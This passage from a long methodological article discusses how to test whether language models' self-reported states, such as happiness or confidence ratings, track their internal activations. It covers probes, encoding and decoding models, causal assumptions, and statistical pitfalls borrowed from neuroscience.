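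Weichwald and colleagues argue that such exact cancellations are unlikely as long as nothing in nature favours them. Training might favour them. If developers reward a model for accurate answers, and subtracting a nuisance signal makes its answers more accurate, training will favour subtracting that signal as exactly as possible. In this example, the error concerns a single entry of the activation. A researcher who tested the combination X₁ − X₂ would still find a perfect correlation with the rating. This is a reason to apply the rules to meaningful directions, such as probe scores, instead of individual entries.

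Besides cancellation, *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) lists "exclusive or" connections as a way for a cause to go unnoticed. Suppose a model gives a high rating when exactly one of two features is on. If each feature is on half the time, independently of the other, neither is related to the rating by itself, and R2 would wrongly rule out both as causes.

The rules also assume that independence tests never err. With limited data, "irrelevant" means only that researchers found no dependence. In the EEG study, a source counted as irrelevant if its p-value across participants was above 0.10, and one of the four indirect effects only just qualified, at 0.126. With language models, researchers can instead run so many conversations that even a trivial dependence becomes detectable, and few features are likely to be exactly independent of the report, since every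 activation comes from the same prompt as the report. R2 would then almost never exclude anything if applied strictly. To use it, researchers would have to decide in advance how weak a dependence they will treat as none.

### When activations determine one another

Decoding relevance has a deeper problem in a language model, because the activations are deterministic functions of one another. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) explains the problem in general with a chain X → Y → Z, in which Y is an exact function of X. Y is the direct cause of Z, but it adds no information about Z once we know X. By the logic of R6, we would wrongly conclude that Y is not a direct cause of Z.

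Transformers contain many such chains. A token's layer-20 activations are an exact function of the layer-10 activations for that token and all earlier ones. A perfect decoder that had every layer-10 activation would therefore gain nothing from layer 20, even though layer 10 can influence the report only through later layers.

Later activations can also determine earlier ones, in principle. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts have zero probability of producing the same final activation at the last token in a standard transformer, given the random weights from which training starts. They also made billions of comparisons in six models and found no matches. So that activation in principle identifies the whole prompt, which determines every other activation.

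These facts make the rules fail for a perfect decoder. If we remove any one activation, the others still determine its value, so no activation is relevant in decoding. R6 and R8 then imply that no activation directly causes the rating. But the final activation does, because the model computes the probabilities of the ten digits from it.

A linear probe trained on a few thousand conversations can't reconstruct layer 20 from layer 10, so adding layer 20 to its input may well improve its predictions, but that wouldn't show that the report depends on layer 20. A linear decoder's weights also can't show which feature the rating depends on if one feature is exactly twice another. If X₂ = 2X₁ and R = X₂, the weights (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0.5) all predict the rating perfectly, and the data can't distinguish between them.

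One way around this is to use fewer features. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) notes that faithfulness can fail among the entries of a vector while still holding between whole vectors. Researchers could similarly replace thousands of entries with a few probe scores from one layer, such as scores for happiness and politeness. No score would be an exact function of the others, so the decoding test would be informative again. But anything they left out could then be a hidden common cause of a score and the report. Weichwald and colleagues warn that it is hard to reduce the number of features without discarding causally important ones.

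Statisticians have also adapted their methods to deterministic relations, for instance by adding tests that detect them. According to *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021), earlier methods of this kind can only narrow the causal structure down to a set of candidates and do not allow for hidden common causes.

### What a language model offers in return

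In neuroimaging, hidden common causes are always possible because a scanner records only a coarse summary of brain activity. A researcher with access to a language model can record every activation. The order of computation is also known, so nobody has to infer from data that layer 10 influences layer 20. It is still hard to tell from recordings whether a particular state affects the report. A decoder that uses every activation can't separate causes from redundant copies, and using only a few features makes hidden common causes possible again.

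Researchers can test what an activation causes by setting it directly. In the framework that Weichwald and colleagues use, X is a cause of R if the probabilities of R change when something outside the system sets X to different values. Brain scanners can't set neural activity, although neuroscientists can control some neurons in animals with light (optogenetics). Setting activations in a language model takes a few lines of code. Mehrafarin and Konstas, for example, recorded activations while a model reasoned step by step, and inserted them one at a time into a run where the same model had to answer immediately. They didn't change the prompt or the weights, and they always took the most probable next token, so any change in the answer had to come from the inserted activation.

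When researchers set the activation themselves, it replaces the stimulus as the experimental variable, and the report is the measured effect. They can assign the activation's values at random, which rules out common causes just as randomising prompts does. Haufe and colleagues make a related point about optogenetics, where brain activity becomes the experimental variable and behaviour becomes the data to explain.

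In both invented examples, changing X₂ directly helps distinguish between possible causal structures. In the mood example, adding 1 to X₂ leaves the rating unchanged if tone is only a by-product of mood, but raises the average rating by 0.5 if tone affects mood. In the informality example, adding 1 to X₂ without changing X₁ has no effect on the rating if the rating comes from elsewhere, but lowers it by 1 if the model computes it as X₁ − X₂.

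## How would the paired test be run on a language model?

The paired test is a design assembled from published parts. None of the experiments it draws on used every step, although Martorell and Bianchi came close. In outline, researchers would:

1. choose a state, and a label for it that does not depend on what the model reports
2. train a probe for the state and check it without using any reports
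3. record the model's activations during a conversation, before anyone asks about the state
4. ask for the report in a copy of the conversation, then discard the copy
5. fit a decoding model from activations to report, and an encoding model from report to activations
6. score both on conversations that played no part in the fitting, next to a predictor that sees only the text

### Choosing a state and a label

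Researchers can label a model's internal state most easily by altering that state themselves. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, added a vector for pain, sadness or fear to several models' activations while they worked on neutral tasks, so the label is the name of the vector. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave a model nine numbered sentences, altered its activations on one of them, and asked it to identify that sentence. These labels are certain, but the states are artificial, so a model might fail to report an added vector and still report a state that arises in the usual way.

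Training can also produce a state with a known label. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained models to choose between products for invented characters. Each character cared about five attributes, such as a washing machine's noise and price, with weights drawn at random so that the models could not guess them from common sense. The researchers used each model's choices to estimate the weights it had learned, then asked it in a separate conversation to state them. Early in training, the learned weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.82, but the stated weights correlated with the learned ones at only 0.25. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the models to state their weights. However, a learned preference is a lasting disposition rather than a passing state such as a mood.

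For confidence, the label can come from outside the model. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, had Google's Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions and then state its confidence in each answer, from "no chance" to "almost certain". It answered 77.4% correctly. If we pick one right and one wrong answer at random, the right one has the higher stated confidence about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. The reports therefore carry some information about correctness, but this doesn't show that they match an internal estimate of confidence, because that estimate could be wrong.

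There is no known correct rating for a model's happiness in an ordinary conversation, so Martorell and Bianchi varied the situation instead. They wrote 40 of their 100 conversation topics to push the model towards one end of a scale, with subjects such as a rejected application or a new baby in the family. Without that variety, the model's state might barely change, leaving little for a rating to track.

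The situation is only a rough guide to the model's state. A probe gives a finer measure, but researchers have to check it without using the ratings. Martorell and Bianchi ran two checks on each of their four probes in eight models. They steered the model in opposite directions along the probe and showed both responses to another model, which picked the intended one (the happier one, for example) more often than chance in every case. They also told the model to respond "in the happiest way possible" or in the opposite way, deleted the instruction, and computed the probe score on the response. The scores differed in the expected direction in all 32 combinations of probe and model, and clearly in 31. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that the probes may still measure the mood a response expresses rather than a state separate from it.

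### Recording first and asking in a copy

In a transformer, later tokens don't affect the activations at earlier ones, so the activations in a conversation are the same whether or not a question about happiness follows. Kumaran and colleagues relied on this when they looked for confidence at the line break right after the model's answer, before any request for a rating appears.

Asking the model for a rating can affect the rest of the conversation. Martorell and Bianchi therefore copy the conversation up to a given reply, add the rating question to the copy, and record the probabilities of the ten digits. They then discard the copy and continue the original conversation without the question. If the ratings stayed in the conversation, a model that had answered 7 at one turn could answer 7 at the next just by repeating itself.

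Copies also let researchers ask several questions at the same point, such as how happy the user seems or how long the last response was. If the happiness score predicts the answers to these questions as well as it predicts the model's rating of itself, it has no special link with that rating. Researchers can't run this procedure on people, because a person can't return to the state they were in before the first question.

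The weighted average of the digits is more useful here than the most probable digit, which tends to be one of a few values and so hides much of the variation the test needs. The average also uses only the first token of the answer. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* likewise scores only the first token, so that the model cannot infer the rest of its answer from words it has already written.

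Ratings from the same conversation share a topic and much of their text, so they should all go into either the training data or the test data. Ferrara held out whole tasks, and Rubin and colleagues held out whole passages. The choice of what to hold out also limits the conclusion because, as Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out, a claim about a model extends only as far as its successful predictions. A decoder that succeeds on new conversations about familiar topics may have learned how the language model usually answers on each topic. Ruling this out would require a test on new topics.

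### Two decoders that are easy to confuse

Researchers train a report decoder to predict the model's rating from activations recorded before the question. They train a state probe without using the ratings, on independent contrasts such as responses written under happy and sad instructions. They then compute the probe's score on the same activations the decoder uses and compare it with the rating.

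Kumaran and colleagues trained report decoders to predict Gemma's stated confidence. Six summaries of the probabilities Gemma gave to the words of its answer explained 10% of the variance in that confidence, and activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Information that predicts the report was therefore present before Gemma was asked for the report, and much of that information was not in those probabilities. But a report decoder uses whatever predicts the rating. Suppose a model gives a high happiness rating whenever the user has said "thank you". The decoder would predict the ratings well from traces of "thank you" in the activations, whether or not the model has any state resembling happiness.

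A state probe tests for one named state, such as happiness. If the probe's score rises and falls with the ratings, the ratings track something that also distinguishes happy responses from sad ones. If it doesn't, the ratings may still track a different state.

The state probe's score is a weighted sum of activations. A linear report decoder trained on the same activations could use the same weights, so with enough data it should predict the rating at least as well as the score does. If the decoder explains 45% of the variance in the ratings and the happiness score explains only 5%, most of what predicts the ratings is something other than happiness as the probe measures it.

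Only a state probe can reveal a state that a model does not report. In Ferrara's experiment, a probe at the last token before the report distinguished injected pain from injected sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy. The smaller models almost never named the pain when asked. In all 17,640 of its reports, Qwen2.5-32B, without extra training, replied that nothing had changed. A report decoder could not have learned anything from those reports because they were all the same.

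A model's failure to name the injected state could also mean that the set-up can't register a correct report. To rule this out, Ferrara trained a small set of extra weights to make the models name the state, and the models then named it on all 40 unseen tasks. Ferrara's earlier *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) used a similar control. None of eight models could tell a real change to its activations from a sham one, but a model fine-tuned for the task could do so almost perfectly.

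A state probe's success is weak evidence of what the model can report. Rubin and colleagues compared a probe with the model's own answers on the same trials at several stages of training. Early in training, the probe identified the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model answered at chance, 11.1%. In the finished base model, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. The probe beat chance even before training, when the network's weights were random (37.2%, against 11.3% with shuffled labels).

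### Where to read the activations

A report decoder succeeds by construction if it reads the last layer at the position where the model is about to write its rating. The model rescales that activation, which we can call h, and multiplies it by a fixed list of weights for each token. If u₇ and u₃ are the weights for "7" and "3", then

log (P(7) / P(3)) = (u₇ − u₃) · h

The right-hand side is already a linear decoder, and nobody had to train it.

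Earlier layers at the same position are only somewhat safer, because the model may already be forming its answer there. Kumaran and colleagues removed the information about Gemma's trivia answer, which made its stated confidence collapse. They then put back the original activation at this position, and in late layers this restored the confidence almost completely. They call that result expected, because the activation goes straight to the output, and they treat the effects at the earlier line break as more informative.

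A state probe can fail at the answer position, but one of Ferrara's probes identified the injected condition from the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B with 99.5% accuracy, even though the output did not favour the right answer. Agreement between probe and rating is harder to interpret at this position because, as Martorell and Bianchi warn, the probe may partly pick up the rating itself. The question may also have changed the state, an effect known as reactivity.

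The main comparison should therefore use activations from before the question. Martorell and Bianchi average the probe score over the whole preceding reply. This average differs from a score at the answer token because it comes before the question and because it covers many tokens. To separate these differences, they also compute the score at single tokens, one at the start of the preceding reply and one at the start of the next reply in the original conversation. The second token matches the answer token except that it follows the user's real next message instead of the rating question.

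### Predicting activations from a report

The encoding model predicts the activation from the rating r. In its simplest form it is

ĥ = a + r b

where a and b are lists of fitted numbers, each with one entry per entry of the activation. The usual score for such a prediction is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (squared error of the prediction) / (squared error of always guessing the mean)

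An FVE of 1 means the prediction is perfect, and 0 means it is no better than guessing the mean. Predictions from a single rating r can't reach a high FVE because they all lie on one straight line in a space with thousands of dimensions, while the real activation also varies with the topic, the grammar and much else.

Suppose an activation has 4,000 independent dimensions. One of them, the happiness direction v, has a variance of 10, and each of the others has a variance of 1, so the total variance is 4,009. If the rating correlates with the happiness score at 0.8, it explains 64% of the variance along v, or 6.4 units. That is only 0.16% of the total variance, so the FVE is close to zero even though the relationship is strong.

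Researchers can avoid this by scoring the prediction only along the state direction, comparing ĥ · v with h · v. In the invented case, the score is 0.64. The direction has to come from the independent contrasts, because researchers who searched the activations for the direction the rating predicts best would find an apparently good one in almost any data set.

With one rating and one state score, linear prediction works equally well in both directions because the squared correlation is the same. The encoding model adds something when there are more variables. It can predict the scores of several states from the happiness rating, which shows whether the rating correlates mainly with happiness or just as much with interest or politeness. It can also include the text as a predictor, which shows whether the rating adds any information about the state beyond what the text provides. These comparisons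 matter because, as Kriegeskorte and Douglas argue, the success of a single encoding or decoding model does little to narrow down the possible explanations.

Another way to score the encoding model is to use it to identify which of N conversations a report belongs to. Brain researchers do this with pictures. In *Neural encoding with unsupervised spiking convolutional neural network*, an encoding model predicted the brain response to each of 120 photographs, and the researchers matched each recorded response to the closest prediction. Using the 500 voxels that the model predicted best, they identified 116 of the photographs for one participant and 109 for the other. The approach also extends to new material. By contrast, according to *Image identification from brain activity using the population receptive field model*, a classifier trained on houses and faces cannot tell animals from trees,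 because it can only choose among the categories it has learned.

For a language model, researchers would predict an activation from each of N reports and match each recorded activation to the closest prediction. Guessing would be right 1/N of the time. Single-digit reports limit accuracy because conversations with the same rating get the same predicted activation. If 100 conversations have whole-number ratings spread evenly from 0 to 9, ten share each rating, so even a perfect encoding model would be right only 10% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing. Using the weighted average, or ratings of several different states, would distinguish more of the conversations.

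Reports in words could distinguish still more conversations, given a model that predicts activations from text, but they can also be matched by topic alone. For example, a report that mentions bread can be matched to the conversation about baking even if it contains no information about the model's state. The N conversations should therefore share a topic and differ mainly in the state.

### How much the text already explains

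The activations reflect the conversation, so a report decoder may succeed by recovering what anyone could have read there. Researchers can check by training another predictor on the text alone, including the model's own replies. Consider an invented result for happiness ratings in unseen conversations:

| Predictor | Variance in the rating explained |
|---|---|
| Text alone | 0.40 |
| Activations alone | 0.45 |
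| Both | 0.46 |

We can divide this variance into parts:

- activations beyond the text: 0.46 − 0.40 = 0.06
- text beyond the activations: 0.46 − 0.45 = 0.01
- shared by both: 0.40 + 0.45 − 0.46 = 0.39
- explained by neither: 1 − 0.46 = 0.54

Of the 0.45, 0.39 is also available from the text, so 0.45 isn't good evidence by itself that the ratings track an internal state. The shared 0.39 doesn't count against the ratings either, because the conversation may affect the ratings through the model's state.

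Only the remaining 0.06 bears on privileged access, which Singh and colleagues treat as necessary but not sufficient for introspection. Even that amount depends on how good the text predictor is. A powerful enough predictor could recompute the activations and close the gap, while a simple one might miss something the activations reflect, such as sarcasm.

The 0.06 gain may also have nothing to do with happiness. To find out, researchers could add only the happiness score to the text. If the variance explained rises from 0.40 to 0.41, the other 0.05 comes from something else in the activations. If it rises to 0.46, the happiness score accounts for the whole gain.

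### What each pattern of results leaves open

In the table below, decoding succeeds if activations from before the question predict the rating in unseen conversations. Encoding succeeds if the rating predicts the state score in those conversations. The table assumes that the probe has passed its checks and that the state varied between conversations.

Under rule R5 of Weichwald and colleagues, success in both directions would still not determine the cause. If the test failed in both directions, that result would apply only to the conditions tested. For example, Rubin and colleagues' finished model picked out the altered sentence 89.6% of the time when they made the change at the first layer, but only 37.7% with an equally strong change six layers later.

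| Decoding: activations predict the report | Encoding: report predicts the state score | Explanations left open |
|---|---|---|
| succeeds | succeeds | The state helps to produce the report. Or the conversation affects both separately, or a related state produces the report. |
| succeeds | fails | The report depends on another state or on the topic. Or the probe misses the part of the state that matters, or the relationship is not linear. |
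| fails | succeeds | The decoder had too little data to fit its thousands of weights, or it used a different layer or token from the probe. A decoder given only the state score should succeed. |
| fails | fails | The report does not depend on the state, for instance because the model gives whatever answer suits its trained character. Or the ratings barely vary, or they depend on the state in a way that linear models miss. |

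## What makes an encoding or decoding result look stronger than it is?

A single common mistake in the analysis can make a decoder appear to predict a model's ratings from activations that carry no information about them. Neuroscientists made most of these mistakes first, and often exposed them by running a standard analysis on data that contained no signal.

### Choosing and testing on the same data

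If researchers use the same data to decide what to measure and then to test it, the analysis is circular. The decision favours whatever looked good in those data by chance, and the same chance patterns then inflate the test result. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) demonstrated this with scans of people looking at pictures of objects. In one task participants judged whether each object was animate, and in another whether it was pleasant. The team used all the scans to pick voxels whose activity differed between conditions, and only then split the scans into one half for training a decoder and another for testing it.

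The decoder identified both the object's category and the task with more than 90% accuracy, where chance was 50%. It did equally well after the team replaced the scans with random numbers. When they picked the voxels without using the test half of the data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, it fell to about 75% for the category and to chance for the task.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues found at least one circular analysis in 42% of the 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They did not conclude that all these papers were wrong, because a paper's main claim might not depend on the circular analysis.

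With activations, the usual temptation is to choose the best layer on the test data. Suppose a researcher compares the ratings with a happiness score from each of 20 layers. If no layer has any relationship with the ratings, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one layer passes at the 5% level is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Picking the best of 20 layers also inflates the correlation. With 100 conversations, chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.1, and the highest of 20 independent ones will be about 0.19 on average. Real layers are not independent, since each one adds to the same residual stream. This usually makes the chance of a false positive lower than the 64% for independent layers, but it can still be far above 5%.

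*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found voxels that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it did not correct for the number of voxels tested. For the 2025 version, researchers randomized all the weights of BERT, an early language model from Google, and gave it 300 sentences from film reviews. Some features of its activations still correlated with the sentiment of the reviews at the 5% level, though correcting for the number of tests would remove those correlations. A simple probe also had some success. That result is harder to dismiss, because even a random network passes on some information about which words it received.

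Researchers can avoid circularity by choosing the layer, the token and the probe's settings on one set of conversations and computing the final score once on another. If they have too few conversations to split, they can shuffle the ratings among the conversations, repeat the whole procedure including the choice of layer, and count how often the best shuffled result is at least as good as the real one. Twenty shuffles are just enough for the 5% level, because the smallest possible p-value with B shuffles is 1/(B + 1).

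Sorting data by the same measurements used to calculate a change can also be circular. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (2019) gives the example of researchers who group neurons by their activity before a treatment. The quiet neurons then seem to become more active, partly because some of them were only quiet by chance. Similarly, conversations picked for their low happiness ratings will tend to get higher ratings the next time, even if nothing happens in between. Researchers could pick the conversations using one wording of the question and measure the change with another.

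### Turns from the same conversation

A study with 100 conversations of ten turns each has 1,000 ratings, but not 1,000 independent observations. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) describes the same problem with repeated measurements of one animal or person. In one issue of *Nature Neuroscience*, 12% of the papers treated such measurements as independent, and another 36% may have, but gave too little detail to tell.

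How much this matters depends on ρ, the correlation between two ratings from the same conversation. For estimating an average rating from N conversations of m turns, the equivalent number of independent ratings is

Nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.6, the 1,000 ratings carry about as much information as 156 independent ones. A researcher who uses 1,000 as the sample size when computing a p-value will find significant results far too often.

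A decoder can also score well because turns from the same conversation are similar. A ρ of 0.6 means that 60% of the variance in the ratings lies between conversations. If turns from one conversation appear in both the training and the test data, a decoder can identify the conversation from its vocabulary and predict that conversation's average rating in the training data. This leakage alone could explain nearly 60% of the variance in the test ratings without any link to an internal state, and the decoder would fail completely on a new conversation.

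Splitting the data by conversation and by topic, as the paired test requires, prevents this. To estimate uncertainty, researchers can resample whole conversations instead of single turns. They can also subtract each conversation's average rating and average probe score from the values at each turn, then check whether the remainders correlate. This tests whether ratings follow the state from turn to turn, but it discards any real difference in state between conversations.

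### Decoders that can memorise

A decoder with enough adjustable weights, even a linear one, can fit almost any labels in its training data. Kriegeskorte and colleagues point out that a flat boundary can always separate 100 points in 100 dimensions, however arbitrary the labels. Activations can have thousands of dimensions. Testing on new data exposes this overfitting, but it doesn't catch a decoder that computes the answer itself from raw information. Neuroscientists have mostly avoided nonlinear decoders for this reason. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) explain in *Decoding the Brain* that a nonlinear decoder can extract information that is present in a region but that the brain itself could not use.

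*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured how well probes can memorise labels, using ELMo, a language model from 2018. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to read each word's part of speech from ELMo's activations. They also trained probes on a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary was given a random part of speech, so that "dog" might always count as a verb. A probe can learn these random labels only by memorising them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

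| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network gained 0.1 points on the real task and over 20 on the random one. In a second task, where the probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, it scored slightly higher with random answers (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%). Using fewer hidden units, training on less data and penalizing large weights each raised selectivity in some settings. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably raise it.

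Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4).

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as the baseline for probes, but researchers have to adapt the random labels to whatever shortcut a probe could use. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained probes to predict which activations from a chain of reasoning would help a model answer directly. They worried that the probes might rely on position, because activations from early in the chain helped more often. In one control, they gave all activations at the same position the same random label. In another, they shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers they focused on scored higher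 than the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen. The score is the probability of ranking a random helpful activation above a random unhelpful one, so guessing gives 0.5.

The same idea would apply to happiness ratings if a model tends to give higher ones as a conversation goes on. Researchers could shuffle the ratings among replies with the same turn number and retrain the decoder. If it did as well as before, the original decoder's accuracy came only from information about turn number.

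Control tasks can mislead too, because they assume that the activations don't contain the random labels. Hewitt and Liang's labels depend only on the word, which activations usually do contain. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.5% on such a control task, which made it look unselective, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Low selectivity therefore doesn't prove that the probe learned the task itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends also running the same analysis on a copy of the network with random weights. Rubin's team found that a probe beat chance even in an untrained network, so beating chance is too weak a test.

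### Noisy ratings and noisy probes

Unreliable measurement usually has the opposite effect and makes a good report look bad. A measurement's reliability is the share of its variance that is not random error, and researchers can estimate it by measuring twice and correlating the results. If the errors in the report and the probe are independent, then

expected correlation = true correlation × √(report reliability × probe reliability)

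If the report has a reliability of 0.6 and the probe 0.8, even a perfect relationship between them gives an expected correlation of only √0.48, or 0.69, which is called the noise ceiling. An observed correlation of 0.45 would correspond to a true one of about 0.65. Kriegeskorte and Douglas recommend judging encoding models of the brain by how close they come to this ceiling, since no model can predict the noise in a scan.

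The same text produces the same activations and the same ten probabilities every time, so the noise in these measurements comes from the researchers' choices. A model may give a different rating if the question says "cheerful" instead of "happy" or if the scale runs from 9 to 0, and a probe built from different questions will have a slightly different direction. To estimate reliability, researchers can compare ratings from two wordings of the question, and scores from two probes built separately.

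Ignoring reliability can make one model look better than another. Suppose the true correlation between the state and the ratings is 0.7 in two models and the probe's reliability is 0.8 in both, but the reliability of the ratings is 0.9 in one and 0.4 in the other. The expected observed correlations are then 0.59 and 0.40. Correcting for reliability makes sense if the question is whether ratings depend on the state at all. But a user who reads a single rating gets the noise too, so the corrected correlation overstates how well they can infer the state from it.

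The correction assumes that the probe score and the rating have independent errors. If an enthusiastic writing style raises both, that assumption fails, and their correlation can exceed the supposed ceiling. A highly reliable rating can also be inaccurate. For example, a model that always rates its happiness by the number of exclamation marks in the conversation would give very consistent answers.

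### How far a result generalises

Kriegeskorte and Douglas distinguish three levels at which a model can succeed outside its training data, and each level supports a broader claim.

| Test data | With brain recordings | With a language model |
|---|---|---|
| New measurements | The same photos of a cat and a dog, scanned again | The same conversations, with the rating question reworded |
| New stimuli | Photos of other cats and dogs | New conversations written in the same way |
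| A new population of stimuli | Artificial images with only some of a cat's features | Conversations with real users, for a decoder trained on scripted ones |

The retina illustrates the lowest level of generalization. Two different photographs produce different activity in the retina, so a decoder trained to tell a photograph of a cat from one of a dog will work when the same photographs appear again, even though the retina doesn't sort images into cats and dogs. Using more photographs doesn't solve this if the same ones appear in training and testing. Only a test on other cats and dogs can show that the decoder responds to the category.

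Success on new stimuli is still weak evidence for a model if researchers haven't tested any others. Kriegeskorte and Douglas use the term "single-model-significance fallacy" for treating a significant result as evidence for the particular model that produced it. For example, a significant linear correlation shows that two variables are related, but not that the relationship is linear. Large samples make the fallacy easier to commit. With 10,000 independent conversations, a correlation of 0.03 is about three standard errors from zero, yet it explains less than 0.1% of the variance.

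Encoding models can lead to a related mistake, the "feature fallacy". Suppose a linear encoding model predicts a language model's activations well from the language model's ratings of its happiness and its calm. A linear model that uses the sum and the difference of the two ratings instead will make exactly the same predictions, so the first model's success can't show that the activations are organised around happiness and calm rather than some mixture of them. Penalising large weights reduces this ambiguity but doesn't remove it.

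Comparing rival models on the same test data and relative to the same noise ceiling helps show how strong a result is. If a happiness score explains 20% of the variance in the ratings, it matters whether a politeness score, or the length of the last reply, explains 5% or 25%. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, argues that the rivals should include everything researchers already know. He estimates that more than three thousand studies of brain networks in a decade may have presented known facts as new discoveries because they skipped this step. For self-reports, one such rival is the predictor that uses only the text.

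### Decodable but unused

A decoder can be free of all these errors and still find information that the system never uses. Ritchie and colleagues use the term "decoder's dictum" for the assumption that decoding information from brain activity is strong evidence that the activity represents it. They argue that the dictum is false, because a decoder will use any difference between conditions, whether or not the brain does. Their best example is visual motion. Most cells in area V5/MT+ respond to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in the primary visual cortex, V1. Yet in one fMRI study a decoder reached 86% accuracy in V1 and only 65% in V5/MT+, so decoding accuracy alone would wrongly suggest that V1 is the area specialized for motion.

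Showing that the activity also predicts behaviour is better evidence that the brain uses the decoded information, though some researchers think it is not enough. In one study, an object's shape could be decoded from two visual areas, but the information was clearer when participants answered correctly in only one of them, which suggests that this area drives the answers. But an area can also predict behaviour because its information correlates with what the brain uses. Similarly, a decoder could predict a language model's ratings from information that merely correlates with what the model uses to produce them.

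Ritchie and colleagues want a psychological theory to connect the activity to behaviour in more detail. For instance, people take longer to categorise objects when the brain activity they evoke lies close to a decoder's boundary between categories, as a standard theory of decisions predicts. A comparable prediction for self-reports might be that a model spreads its probability over more digits when its happiness score is near the middle.

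In a language model, researchers can remove the information and see what changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech and deleted the directions it used from the activations. They repeated this with new probes until none could do better than guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT's final step predict words from the remaining activations. Before any removal, it predicted the correct word 94% of the time. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

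| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

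Probes could find the start and end of phrases well above the 59% that guessing would give, but removing this information did not make BERT worse at predicting words. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. The effect of removal also depends on the task. When BERT had to predict words hidden from it, removing phrase boundaries reduced its accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9% for starts and 56.2% for ends. Across the six properties they tested, Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between a probe's accuracy and the damage from removal, although six is a small sample.

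Removal tests can also mislead. Deleting grammatical relations took 738 directions, and removing that many at random did almost as much damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) re-examined the method and found that random removal did more damage than targeted removal in two of three cases. By Elazar's standard, those two cases provide no evidence that the model used the property. Two newer methods that delete information more precisely passed this check. A removal that has no effect is also ambiguous, because, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes, a network may have several pathways that are each sufficient for the same behaviour. If researchers deleted a happiness direction at one layer and the ratings stayed the same, the model might have obtained the information by another route.

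None of these critics wants to give up decoding. Elazar and colleagues keep it as a first step because a model can't use information that isn't there. Kriegeskorte and Douglas add that success with a linear decoder is a clue to the format of the information, since a single neuron with enough inputs could read it out directly. This argument works better for transformers than for brains because, apart from some rescaling, each component starts by taking weighted sums of the residual stream's entries, so the next layer can read anything that a linear probe can. With dozens of candidate states and layers to test, it makes sense to discard the states that no probe can find before starting more laborious experiments.

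But such a screen can wrongly reject a state. According to Ritchie and colleagues, single-neuron recordings show that certain areas of a macaque's brain strongly represent whose face the animal is looking at, but researchers failed to decode this from fMRI scans of the same areas. Model activations don't have the coarse resolution of a scan, but a linear probe can still miss a state that the model stores in a nonlinear form or at a token that wasn't probed.

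## Could the report come from the text rather than the internal state?

Suppose a user tells a model about a death in the family. The conversation lowers the model's happiness score, and the model rates its happiness at 3 when asked. The score and the rating agree, but the model may have written 3 only because people describe sad conversations that way. It might have given the same answer whatever the score was.

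A transformer has no way to produce an answer except through its activations. So the question is whether the rating depends on the state that the probe measures, or on other activations that simply carry information about the text. An invented example shows how the score and the rating could agree without either affecting the other. Let T be the mood of the text, with a variance of 1, and

probe score = T + noise
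rating = T + noise

where the two noise terms are independent and each has a variance of 1. The score and the rating correlate at 0.5, but among conversations with equally gloomy text they don't correlate at all. Researchers could look for this by comparing only such conversations, if they could measure everything in the text that affects the rating. Since they can't, they usually compare the model with an observer who sees only the text.

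### Labels made from activations

*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can learn to report their activations from examples. Its method was adapted from neurofeedback, in which people watch a live readout of their brain activity and learn to change it. The sentences it used came from ETHICS, a collection of short first-person descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour.

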